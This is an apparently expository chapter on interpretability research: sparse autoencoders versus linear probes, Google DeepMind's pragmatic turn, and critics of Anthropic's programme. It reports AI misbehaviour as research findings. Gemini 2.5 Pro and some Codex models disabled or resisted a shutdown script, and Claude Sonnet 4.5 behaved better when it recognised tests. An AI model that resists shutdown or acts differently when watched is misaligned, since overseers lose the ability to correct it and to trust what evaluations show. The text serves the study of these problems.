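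The 2025 review of open problems also shows that the labs did not define the field's problems alone. Apollo Research compiled it for the funder Schmidt Sciences, and Sharkey and colleagues came from 18 organisations. Only a handful worked at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The others included Bau, Geiger and other academics, as well as staff of EleutherAI, Goodfire and other small organisations. But the affiliations date from January 2025 and can hide where people's ideas came from. For example, Nanda is listed under Google DeepMind, and Tom McGrath, who had commented on *Toy Models* while at DeepMind, is listed under Goodfire.

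## Google DeepMind's case for letting useful tasks decide

By early 2025 researchers had eight measures for ranking sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but little evidence on whether to use them at all. The question mattered more to Google DeepMind's interpretability team than to most, since it had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and had released the largest public set. In March 2025, in a post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the team reported that SAEs had performed worse than linear probes on a practical task, and that it was lowering the priority of fundamental SAE research. By December it had developed this lesson into general advice on choosing interpretability projects.

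### Why the team wanted a practical test

Smith and colleagues couldn't check latents against a model's true features, but they thought SAEs clearly find more structure than chance would produce. Still, when they typed an ordinary sentence into Neuronpedia, the latents that activated often had no clear explanation. They concluded that current SAEs were far from finding a canonical set of concepts, and weren't sure models have one.

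An imperfect tool could still help explain why a model behaves strangely, or show whether it only pretends to share its developers' goals, because a decent approximation of what the model computes might be enough. The team reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with problems this hard, they should make something new possible today. So it looked for a downstream task, one that people can state and score without mentioning interpretability, and compared SAEs with a well-built simple method. Further work on SAEs would be justified if they won, or if they nearly tied while working in a clearly different way. Even if they lost, researchers could use the task to test future SAEs.

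The task had to be measurable and matter to other people, and the team also wanted one where SAEs might have an advantage. The team chose detecting harmful intent in prompts that differ from the training data. An ordinary linear probe can pick up accidental clues, such as the length of the training prompts. The researchers expected a probe limited to a few latents, each with a clear meaning, to be less likely to pick up such clues and so do better on unfamiliar prompts.

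### How the experiment worked

For training, the team used harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. They labeled each request by what the user wanted, not by whether the model complied. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (text meant to get past a model's safety training) to some harmful requests. They also placed harmful-looking text inside innocent requests, such as a request to count its words.

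The probes were trained on 4,046 examples and validated on 1,014 more of the same kind. Another 3,850 "out of distribution" examples came from different datasets and included types of jailbreaks and innocent requests that were not in the training data.

The model was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and the probes worked best on the residual stream at layer 20. Each token in a prompt has its own activation, so the researchers had to combine them. Taking the highest value across the prompt generally worked best. Using only the activation at the token that ends the user's message worked about as well, perhaps because the model gathers information about the whole prompt there.

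A dense linear probe gives each activation h the score

w · h + b

where w contains a weight for every number in h, and b is a constant. A sparse probe uses the SAE's latent values z instead, and only k of them:

Σᵢ∈S vᵢzᵢ + c

Here S is the set of k chosen latents, vᵢ is the weight of latent i, and c is another constant. The researchers tried single latents and sets of 2 to 50. They chose the latents either by how much their average values differed between harmful and harmless prompts, or with a regression that pushes most weights to zero. The two methods gave similar results.

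The first results were disappointing, and the team wondered whether its SAEs were the cause. It had trained them on general text, with no conversations in which the model wrote replies, so they might lack latents for concepts that matter mostly in chat. The researchers therefore trained some SAEs from scratch on chat data and finetuned others by training existing SAEs a little further on it. Both methods helped by about the same amount, and finetuning was easier.

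### What the probes could and couldn't do

The team scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Probe | Prompts like the training data | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Dense linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One latent | Failed to fit the training set | Below the dense probe, though the best finetuned latent sometimes came close |
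| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |
| Dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction | Less than 0.003 below the same probe on the original activations | 0.04 to 0.05 below it |

Finetuning on chat data closed only about half the gap between SAE probes and the dense probe. The sparse probes could match the dense probe on familiar prompts but fell behind on unfamiliar ones, where the researchers had expected them to outperform it. The last row helps explain why. A probe trained on the SAE's copy of the activations did almost as well as the dense probe on familiar prompts but lost ground on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE must have discarded some information that the probe needed there.

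The dense probe scored 0.999, so the experiment could show that SAEs were unnecessary or worse for this task, but could hardly have shown that they were better. It also covered only one concept at one layer of one model. Smith and colleagues had not expected linear probes to do so well on a task that seemed so complex, and suggested using them to monitor for unsafe behaviour, since they need little compute.

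A commenter on the post thought the comparison was unfair to SAEs. The researchers had started from a human concept and a labelled dataset, and a linear probe is close to ideal for finding the direction that fits such labels. An SAE finds whatever concepts the model uses, and how the model represents harmful intent might differ slightly from how the dataset labels it. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request.

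This is a good argument that the result doesn't prove the latents aren't real features. It is a weaker defense of SAEs as a practical tool, because people who monitor a model usually have a concept in mind.

### Finding mistakes in the data

SAEs did help the team find accidental differences between the two datasets. One of the latents that best separated them seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless set contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team also found and removed other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets.

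This complicates the comparison, because the dense probe then trained on data that the SAE had helped to clean. Otherwise it might have learned the same false clues and done worse on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers acknowledged this, but thought they could plausibly have found the problems without an SAE. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had achieved similar results with simple methods, for example by reading the texts that activated a linear probe most strongly. (Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both projects, so the two are not fully independent.)

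Researchers can also use an SAE to find problems in a dataset intended for a different model. They could run the data through Gemma 2, which already has SAEs, before using the data to train a probe on a larger model that has none.

### Four explanations for the failure

A probe can learn three kinds of pattern. Noise is specific to the training examples and disappears with enough data. Spurious correlations, like the question marks, hold throughout one dataset but not elsewhere. The true signal holds everywhere. Both kinds of probe did nearly perfectly on new examples from the datasets they were trained on, so noise wasn't the problem, and the SAE probes must have relied more on spurious correlations.

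Smith and colleagues considered four possible reasons:

- **Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.** Even a perfect SAE would then need many latents to describe it. This might be a basic problem with SAEs, since people want to detect exactly this sort of concept. Or the concept itself might be vague and depend on who labelled the data, though it would then be surprising that linear probes generalise so well.
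- **The latents may be messy.** The right concepts exist in the model, but the SAE doesn't learn them cleanly.
- **The dictionary may be incomplete.** If it lacks some of the relevant directions, the probe has to approximate them with other latents.
- **False clues may have clear latents too.** A question mark is a perfectly good concept, so a sparse probe has no particular reason to prefer harmful intent.

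Better training might fix the second and third problems, but the first could be fundamental. Researchers could address the fourth by removing suspicious latents, though cleaning the data had already had much the same effect. The team guessed that several of these problems were present. It was also now much less sure of its original prediction, and doubted whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe here. If an ideal SAE shouldn't, the experiment is a weaker test of SAE quality than the team had intended, but there is also one less reason to expect SAEs to be useful.

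### Better scores that were hard to interpret

The March post also gave reasons to distrust the usual measures of SAEs. Researchers often have a language model write and test an explanation for each latent, then average the scores. This gives a very rare latent the same weight as one that is active all the time. Suppose an SAE has 900 latents with perfect explanations, each active on 0.1% of tokens, and 100 latents that no one can explain, each active on 10%. The plain average is 0.9, but weighting each latent by how often it is active lowers the average to 0.08. The team recommended reporting both averages.

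It also tried to get rid of these very frequent latents. The usual penalty in a JumpReLU SAE depends only on the average number of active latents, so it treats two latents that are each active on 10% of tokens the same as one active on 19% and another on 1%. The team added a squared term, which makes the penalty proportional to

Σᵢ (fᵢ + fᵢ²/f₀)

where fᵢ is the share of tokens on which latent i is active, and f₀ sets the point where the squared term begins to dominate. If f₀ is 10%, the first pair costs 0.40 and the second 0.56, so training favours the first.

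The change removed most of the frequent latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. But the researchers couldn't say whether the new SAEs were better. The frequent latents might have represented something real that nobody yet understood, or training might have split each one into several rarer latents that were just as obscure. They hadn't tried the new SAEs on any practical task.

### What the team stopped, and what it kept

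Smith and colleagues called the probing results disheartening but said they didn't justify a change of course by themselves. Other groups had found similar weaknesses when using SAEs for probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and most of the successes that included a fair comparison were in niche or contrived settings. No single failure meant much, because nobody knew which tasks suit SAEs best. But the team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find convincing cases where they outperform other methods.

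The team stopped prioritising research on understanding and improving SAEs themselves, but only "for the moment". It still recommended SAEs for exploring mysterious behaviour. It did not stop using them or call them useless, and it said explicitly that it was not asking everyone else to stop working on them. It said it might return to SAE research if it found an important and tractable direction, or if others made significant progress on the core problems.

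The Google DeepMind team thought that SAEs and related methods, including transcoders, were unlikely to be a "gamechanger" any time soon and might never be. The field had invested heavily in SAEs, and the team thought the best justification was that SAEs might transform the rest of interpretability. Since this now seemed less likely, the team speculated that the field was "over-invested", but didn't estimate how much investment would be right.

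The team recommended that people still working on SAEs compete less over sparsity and reconstruction and work more on specific flaws. It gave Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example, because a fairly small change had substantially reduced absorption. It also wanted SAEs that need less compute, since people who no longer expect to find a model's true units can accept lower quality.

The team planned to move to three other topics. One was model diffing, which compares two models, such as the same model before and after some training. The others were models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive and models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

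The interpretability researcher Sam Marks replied that how much people should change their minds about SAEs depends on what they had hoped for. Those who saw SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety, Anthropic's idea of checking a complete list of features, should probably change their minds a lot. Marks had always treated SAEs as a fancy way of clustering activations, and thought that vague understanding might already be enough for useful applications.

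Marks also disagreed about where interpretability's value lies, attributing only about 35% of its expected value to discovering unexpected problems. He gave more weight to cases where people know what is wrong but can't collect data that isolates it. Suppose a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies relies partly on gender, and every available example mixes gender with profession. A probe for gender needs labelled examples that separate the two. With an SAE, a researcher can inspect the latents and switch off the ones about gender. Marks admitted that deleting certain words also worked well on this task, which made it weaker evidence for SAEs. Another commenter doubted that such cases would arise often if people put as much effort into the data as into interpretability.

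### From one result to a method for choosing projects

In December 2025 the team described its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda and colleagues start from the goal of making artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, turn out well. They want their research to pay off within about ten years, and especially value work that would help if AGI arrives in two to five. Their process has four steps:

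1. Choose a "North Star", a goal that would clearly help. For example, future models shouldn't behave differently when someone is testing them.
2. Find a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that tracks this goal. One could take a current model that behaves better when it recognises a test, and try to suppress the recognition.
3. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and linear probes. Develop something more complex only if these fail.
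4. Keep checking that success on the proxy task would still be progress towards the goal.

A proxy task can be a benchmark or a prediction that follows from an explanation and could turn out wrong. If a single direction makes a model refuse harmful requests, for instance, removing that direction should make the model comply. The team prefers predictions that don't mention interpretability concepts. Showing that a vector increases blackmail is better evidence than showing that a latent is "causally meaningful" and has a convincing label.

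The team's study of Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates the third step. The model was solving maths problems on a computer and learned that the computer would soon shut down. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. This could be a sign of a drive for self-preservation. The researchers investigated by reading the model's written reasoning rather than studying its activations, and the reasoning suggested that the model was confused about whether to finish the problems or obey the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown takes priority over everything else, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation there. In a follow-up, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may not cover every model.

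The team suggests a time limit for projects that begin with curiosity instead of a task. It aims for two weeks, though the right length depends on the experiments. At the end, researchers look for a proxy task that can confirm what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they should usually move on, and extend the deadline at most once.

One such project began with two trainees using SAEs to study why models make up facts. They found latents that seemed to be active only for people and things the model knew about, or only for those it didn't. They tested this idea by steering with the latents, and could make the model invent answers when it would normally admit ignorance, or claim ignorance about simple facts. They chose this test only after finding the latents, which the team considers acceptable.

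### Why the team changed its mind about 2024

The team gave two main reasons for the change. First, models had become more interesting to study because they now showed behaviour that earlier safety researchers could only speculate about, such as exploiting loopholes in their training and recognising tests. Second, ambitious reverse engineering had made less progress than the team had hoped. Larger SAEs kept finding new concepts but still left a significant error that showed no sign of disappearing.

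In a companion post, Google DeepMind's team explained why models that reason at length are particularly hard to reverse-engineer. A model with about 50 layers can carry out roughly 100 sequential steps for one token. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it can carry out about 100,000, because each token becomes input for the next. Tools such as attribution graphs trace the computation for one token back through the layers and treat the earlier text as fixed. If the model writes "Wait", notices a mistake and starts again, explaining the last token of its answer may show only that it copied the answer from its reasoning.

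Looking back on its work in 2024, the team considered it a significant tactical error to have measured progress by sparsity and reconstruction. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and no one knew how valuable a somewhat smaller error would be. The team thought it had learned little about the value of SAEs in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, and far more once it tested them on tasks.

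The results on those tasks were mixed. SAEs did poorly as probes and at removing knowledge, though another group found they had an advantage in detecting personal information, which disappeared on English-only data. But SAEs had helped researchers discover unexpected things inside models, including a hidden goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda wrote that SAEs are "pretty great" when researchers don't know what is happening and need ideas, but do worse than steering and linear probes when researchers already know which concept they want.

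The team also accepted that it was, strictly speaking, giving up on complete reverse engineering. It wanted reverse engineering to remain one bet among several, judged by what it achieves on tasks. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, posted four days later, defends full understanding as the goal. It argues that understanding a mechanism makes it easier to work out what is really going on, and that researchers are still finding simpler circuits that describe models faithfully.

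### What happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model took no misaligned actions in scenarios that tempted it to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence, but it often remarked that the scenario seemed to be a test. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic steered the model away from this awareness, the measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to about 8%.

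The simplest steering vectors came from pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described the assistant as an AI undergoing testing, and the second as an AI talking to a user. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each and subtracted one from the other:

v = h(test) − h(conversation)

While the model worked on a scenario, they then replaced each activation h at the chosen layer with h − αv, where α sets the strength. Nothing happens if α is too small, and the model produces nonsense if it is too large. Nanda and colleagues point out that this worked without a deep understanding of the model, and that SAEs did no better despite years of work on them.

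Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a less tidy experiment. The researchers tried 14 vectors. Ten were SAE latents, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", and only four came from pairs of prompts. On 100 scenarios, all 14 made the model mention testing less often. The highest rate of misaligned actions was 8–9%, but most vectors produced rates between 1% and 5%, or none. Ten random latents produced no misaligned actions, so the effect didn't come just from disturbing the model.

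The comparison between SAEs and simpler vectors also wasn't controlled, because the SAE vectors all had the same length while the lengths of the others varied. In a second experiment with longer conversations, the vectors that increased several kinds of bad behaviour included one of each type. SAEs had also helped the researchers choose what to study, because four of the latents had become more active on misalignment tests during training. The example therefore supports the claim that a simple vector was good enough and fits Nanda's view that SAEs are useful for finding ideas, but it is weak evidence that SAEs are worse for steering.

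Nanda and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's tests were measuring awareness of evaluation instead of alignment. Anthropic reached a milder conclusion, that awareness of testing explained only part of the good behaviour. Even with the most effective vector, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios. In a set of scenarios about financial crime, steering never produced a misaligned action. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that the vectors contained something related to ethics as well as testing, in which case subtracting them would cause bad behaviour directly.

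The problem persists in Claude Sonnet 5, which mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, though Anthropic has so far found "only modest behavioral effects".

### Can researchers fool themselves with proxy tasks?

Any measure can stop being useful once people optimise for it. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark but still miss every lie from a model that plans its deception more carefully.

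The DeepMind team's answer is to keep the real goal in mind and look for ways the task might differ from it. They recommend testing methods on different data and replacing the task if it no longer tracks the goal. This is sensible, but it relies on researchers noticing that the task they chose has gone wrong, and the team had followed sparsity and reconstruction for months before deciding they were poor guides. Proxy tasks do make such problems easier for outsiders to spot, because outsiders can understand a claim about detecting lies and so more easily see what it leaves out.

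A harder problem is that the goal concerns models that don't exist yet. One commenter pointed out that a trick may work on today's models only because they don't check for it. For example, researchers can sometimes extract a secret by writing the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting it continue. A more capable model might detect this and lie. The commenter suggested training models to check for such tricks and testing methods on them. The team replied that artificial models are useful for testing a specific worry, but discoveries in them might not apply to real ones, so a naturally occurring problem is better when one is available.

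### Does science need more freedom than this?

The longest argument under the December post began with a comment by someone other participants call Richard, apparently the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He argued that asking how each project will have an impact steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He said Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them, and imagined the two considering only plans that would work within ten years.

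He later explained that he had aimed most of his criticism at other parts of AI safety. He distinguished engineering, which tries to make models somewhat safer, from science that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He wanted more of the science and worried that pragmatic interpretability would move away from it. He said mechanistic interpretability was one of only two areas of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him.

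Rohin Shah, a co-author of the March post, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that such work could determine whether a catastrophe happens. He added that "engineering" in Richard's sense includes much of what most people call science. By the end, their main disagreement was about whether many modest improvements reliably reduce the risk from AI, which an argument about research style can't settle. Richard thought they might do harm as easily as good, while Shah expected them to help substantially on balance.

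Bau (2025) made a related case that December in a NeurIPS workshop talk, *In Defense of Curiosity*. The glassmakers of Venice made useful spectacles, and the telescope soon proved useful for spotting distant ships. Galileo had no practical reason to point one at the sky, but he found the moons of Jupiter when he did. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity, because for the first time people can take apart a second example of intelligence and ask what it means to think. After a reader objected that Galileo had been pursuing a serious question about the solar system, Bau agreed and added this context to the written version.

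The examples of Newton, Darwin and Galileo show that curiosity can lead to great discoveries, but not how often it does, because people forget the researchers who followed their curiosity for years and found nothing. Nanda and colleagues accept that the biggest discoveries may come from undirected work and that some of the field should do it, though members of the team disagree about how much. They want the next researcher to be more pragmatic because they expect too many to choose undirected work anyway, as it is the most enjoyable. They describe the two-week limit as a moment to decide whether to continue, and they allow researchers to try successive approaches to the same hard problem. They admit that they find it hard to tell how many people are pursuing complete reverse engineering, so their claim about the balance of the field is partly a guess.

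Lindsey, whose team did the work on Sonnet 4.5, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful along the way, according to the December post. His group takes an interesting question and tries things until it understands what is going on. One of his trainees' projects started with the question "What is the Assistant?" and had no clear goal for a month or two. The researchers then found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the assistant's character. They asked only afterward whether holding the model to this direction would make it harder to jailbreak.

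The Sonnet 4.5 work began in the same way, when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. A high rate of misalignment would have been a bad target, because researchers looking for the vector that caused the most blackmail might have found one that just makes models behave badly. So the team's best example of useful interpretability did not follow its main recipe, though it does fit the advice for exploratory projects.

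Nanda and colleagues keep their limits on curiosity despite Lindsey's success, which they credit partly to his unusually good judgement and partly to access. His team is among the first to look inside each new Claude model and can read private training data, so it has a good chance of finding something important wherever it looks. They expect few of their readers to be in that position.

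## The case that the field followed Anthropic too readily

When Google DeepMind's team gave up on complete reverse engineering in December 2025, some critics thought the outcome had been obvious for years. They make two complaints, which need different evidence. Their technical complaint is that a large network may have no explanation people can use. They also question the judgement of researchers outside Anthropic, who they say took up its programme without holding it to a high enough standard.

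### Why a large model may have no usable explanation

A month after Amodei's essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argued that researchers were treating a complex system as if it were clockwork. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, had doubted the approach for years and left interpretability out of a 2021 survey of unsolved safety problems. The argument has four main premises:

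1. Large AI models are complex systems. Huge numbers of parts interact through weak, non-linear connections, and the whole has properties that a few of the same parts would not have.
2. Scientists usually study such systems from a higher level. Meteorologists don't track molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron.
3. An explanation has to be short enough for people to work with. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep roughly a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte.
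4. Shortening an explanation loses the rare cases where no simple rule gives the right answer. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle these cases, and they are often where the risks are.

A kilobyte description of a terabyte model would be a billion times smaller than the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if such compression were possible, developers could probably make the model itself far smaller.

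The fourth premise is a serious problem for enumerative safety, which must cover rare features as well as common ones. It also fits with what Google DeepMind's team came to believe: networks have some legible structure behind their main behaviour and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance.

The third premise is weaker. Nobody can keep a million-line program in mind, but programmers can still look up the part they need. Similarly, a short account of one behaviour can be useful even if it can't replace the model. The graph for the Dallas question left out most of what Claude was doing, but researchers used it to predict correctly what would happen when they replaced Texas with California.

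An older forum post, *The limited upside of interpretability*, makes a related argument that the quickest way to predict what a complex agent will do in an environment may be to run it there. If so, studying its internals won't replace testing, though it could still help explain a test result.

The second premise is a stronger objection to tracing circuits neuron by neuron than to SAEs. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthen or suppress those patterns. An SAE latent is also a pattern across many neurons, so the two methods differ more in how researchers find the pattern than in the level they study.

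### Five disappointments

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record, in which new methods caused excitement and then ran into trouble:

- **Feature visualisation (2015).** Published images generated to activate a neuron looked meaningful, but ones that nobody had hand-picked were often abstract and strange.
- **Saliency maps.** These highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most. Some maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values.
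- **A neuron in BERT (2021).** The sentences that activated it most had a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when researchers used a different dataset.
- **A circuit in Chinchilla (2023).** DeepMind spent months studying one task in this 70-billion-parameter language model. The components it identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
- **Sparse autoencoders.** In Google DeepMind's test on harmful prompts, they lost to a simple baseline.

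They conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". The list shows that convincing pictures of what a neuron does have repeatedly been wrong. But saliency maps belong to a different line of research. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) says Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps. In the Chinchilla and SAE cases, the researchers who had used the method reported the problems themselves.

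"Nonexistent" also has at least one good counterexample. In 2023 Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to expert players, who found them useful. The example comes from a critic, Charbel-Raphaël, whose *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) rejected nearly every argument that interpretability would make AI safer. He cited the chess study in a later review of that post, but regards it as closer to a very detailed study of behaviour than to reverse engineering, so it supports the case for interpretability in general more than the case for Anthropic's programme.

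### Casper's complaint about evidence

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, made the most specific criticisms in early 2023, before anyone had published an SAE for a large model. In his *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, which he discussed on the AXRP podcast that May, he asked what interpretability tools would let an engineer do. He wanted researchers to predict how a model would handle new inputs, change its behaviour deliberately, or replace it with a simpler program that did the same job. He found that researchers mostly relied on explanations that seemed plausible.

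One of Casper's examples is Redwood's study of sentences about Mary and John, in which GPT-2's circuit discards any name that occurs twice and gives the one that remains. Casper tried a sentence in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone. Both Bob and Charlie occur twice, so the rule gives "Alice", but GPT-2 correctly answered "Charlie". The circuit may well work as described on the study's sentences, but it doesn't explain how GPT-2 identifies the recipient in general.

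Casper also thought researchers judged circuits work by a lower standard than other methods. He listed six things people had already done with other methods, such as finding and removing the neurons responsible for a bias, and asked readers how impressed they would be if circuits researchers did them.

His other complaint was about neglected literature. Machine learning researchers had been studying what they called "entangled" representations since at least 2012, and a 2016 paper on word vectors had already used the word "superposition". *Zoom In* mentioned the work on disentangling only briefly and cited none of it. Casper acknowledged that *Toy Models* did much better. But the new vocabulary had helped create two groups who worked on similar problems and didn't read each other's work. A survey he had co-written covered more than 300 studies of the insides of networks, and only one of its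 21 subsections was about circuits.

Some readers thought "reinventing" was too harsh. One pointed out that solving toy problems has often led to theories that help with real ones. Casper didn't want exploratory work to stop, and said this research had been foundational to his own thinking, but he objected to it taking up most of the effort.

After Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* in May 2024, Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, scored ten predictions he had made about the paper two weeks earlier. Anthropic had done three of the ten things. It hadn't, for example, found and removed a harmful behaviour at least as well as other methods could. Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed, with a score of −0.74, because his probabilities added up to 3.74 achievements and the paper delivered 3. The shortfall was less than one achievement, so his low expectations had been about right.

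He then asked whether "safety washing" (doing research to look safe) explained the team's agenda better than practical safety work did. That is a claim about motives, which the scorecard can't establish. His complaint about evidence is stronger. He wrote that Anthropic had not compared editing with SAEs to any baseline. The paper did include a small comparison with simpler directions, but none with the methods people normally use to change a model. Anthropic also doesn't submit this work to peer review, which might have caught such gaps.

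Casper also worried about the publicity. The investment firm a16z had told policymakers that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Commenters replied that this was the firm's fault, because Anthropic's team had always said much remained to be done.

### Two communities that barely met

Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe come from the older community of researchers who interpret language models. Its members had been publishing close studies of neural language models since at least 2016, and by 2020 they had their own track at the main conference on language processing. They used probes, attention maps and experiments on single neurons. Circuits were a new idea in computer vision, where saliency maps dominated, but when Anthropic's team turned to language, its goals and methods largely continued this community's existing work.

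Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that "mechanistic" often describes who wrote a paper rather than how they did the research. In his 2022 guide, for instance, Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to a study from Bau's group, but he didn't count the study itself as mechanistic. Other researchers had already used the technique on language models in 2020.

One practical cause of the split was that, until mid-2023, most of the newer community's work appeared on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI safety opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous AI. Many academics didn't know the work existed, which newcomers may have mistaken for a lack of interest.

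This was a drawback, because the older community had already learned some of the same lessons. By 2019, researchers had found that some badly designed probes seemed to extract more from random representations than from trained ones, and had begun to insist on proper baselines. Anthropic's team applied part of this lesson in 2023, when it trained an SAE on a model with random weights for comparison. Comparisons between SAEs and simple methods on practical tasks came later.

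The best-known complaint about neglect of earlier research came from Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop. He wrote in 2023 that the paper introducing representation engineering failed to engage with about five years of prior work. Hendrycks co-wrote that paper, so ignoring older research was not limited to people who followed Anthropic.

### Why outsiders followed

In a comment on Google DeepMind's December 2025 post, Hendrycks accused the interpretability community of deference. He wrote that it should reflect on its "genius worship culture" and named Olah, whom he called a close friend of the community's inner circle. The only evidence he gave for this explanation was the approach's long dominance, and he was surprised by how many readers disagreed.

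The dominance of Anthropic's approach alone can't show whether the field followed it too readily, because researchers who copy Anthropic out of admiration and those who find its results convincing will start by doing the same experiments. But the possible explanations lead to different predictions about who would join and when.

If **persuasive results** were the reason, work on SAEs should have increased after a strong paper and some sceptics should have changed their minds, and both happened. Saphra and Wiegreffe list 11 follow-ups to *Towards Monosemanticity* within about a year, ten of them from outside Anthropic. Charbel-Raphaël was "genuinely surprised" that SAEs worked so well, because friends of his had tried the idea earlier without success. Another sceptic, in the debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, also counted the dictionary-learning results in the field's favour.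 But this doesn't explain why people joined before those results existed.

Many junior researchers went into interpretability, as one would expect if its clear entry-level problems attracted them. Charbel-Raphaël reports that 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA in June 2023 were on interpretability, four months before Anthropic's first SAE paper. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many people as its other hackathons. He was less sure that senior researchers were over-represented, which also fits this explanation. One defender of the field suggested a related reason, that people saw no other research direction as equally promising.

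If free tools drove adoption, a method should spread after its software appears. TransformerLens fits this pattern well, but SAEs fit it less well. Bloom released his set of SAEs for GPT-2 four months after Anthropic's paper, so people wanted SAEs before they were easy to get. Linear probes were available the whole time and needed hardly any special software.

Cost explains why so many outsiders studied Gemma 2 with Google DeepMind's SAEs instead of training their own. It doesn't explain why they chose SAEs at all, because probes and steering cost much less. If cost were the main reason, the richest organisations should have pursued other methods. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have afforded almost any approach, yet both trained very large SAEs.

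Hiring and mentoring probably lead newcomers to choose topics that their mentors, employers and funders favour. Consistent with this, Nanda has mentored a large share of MATS scholars, and Anthropic's April 2024 bulletin advertised jobs on the interpretability team alongside its latest research ideas. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that charities linked to effective altruism have given millions in grants for this research, and that academics increasingly call their own work mechanistic. However, academics can adopt that label without changing their experiments. Some of the demand also came from applicants, since interpretability remained the most popular choice among MATS applicants while the organisers were trying to reduce it.

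Deference would lead people to treat the choices of a lab or a crowd as evidence in themselves. This happened in early 2025, after some papers questioned whether SAEs learn anything meaningful, when someone asked on a forum *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* news. The writer, who claimed to be an outsider, estimated that half of mechanistic interpretability was about SAEs and thought it unlikely "that so many talented people went astray". If many researchers reason like this, they can keep a method popular just because others use it.

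But much of the record doesn't look like deference. Outside groups published SAEs before Anthropic did. Google DeepMind's team tested Anthropic's training advice and rejected most of it. One reply to the forum question noted that Apollo Research was already moving away from SAEs, apparently about a month before Google DeepMind announced its own change. Even the introductory *What are polysemantic neurons?* quotes Olah's view that superposition had become "primarily an engineering problem" but adds that other researchers, such as Ryan Greenblatt, were more sceptical about SAEs.

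Easy problems and available mentors best explain why beginners entered the field, while Anthropic's results best explain why established teams turned to SAEs after October 2023. Deference to Anthropic probably contributed in both cases, but nobody has measured how much. A survey asking researchers what evidence convinced them, and what would have changed their minds, would be more informative than another count of papers.

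### What the defenders can say

Several groups discovered SAEs independently, which is good evidence against the claim that people used them only because Anthropic did. When several groups start from the same problem and reach the same method, the method was probably reasonable to try. But these groups got the problem from *Toy Models*, so their agreement is weaker evidence that it was the right problem to work on.

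Defenders can also argue that a method gets a fair test only when many people work on it. Early SAEs had serious flaws such as shrinkage, and a negative result in 2023 might have reflected those flaws rather than a problem with the method. Some experiments also needed a lab. As one commenter told Casper, independent researchers could compare SAEs with baselines, but only a company like Anthropic could find out whether SAEs scaled to a commercial model.

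This works only if people run tests that the method could fail, and the 2024 contest over sparsity and reconstruction mostly wasn't that kind of test. Casper had asked for practical tests in 2023. By 2026 the position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* was arguing that the field should judge explanations partly by what they enable people to do. The critics' standard had gained support within the field, but after most of the investment had been made.

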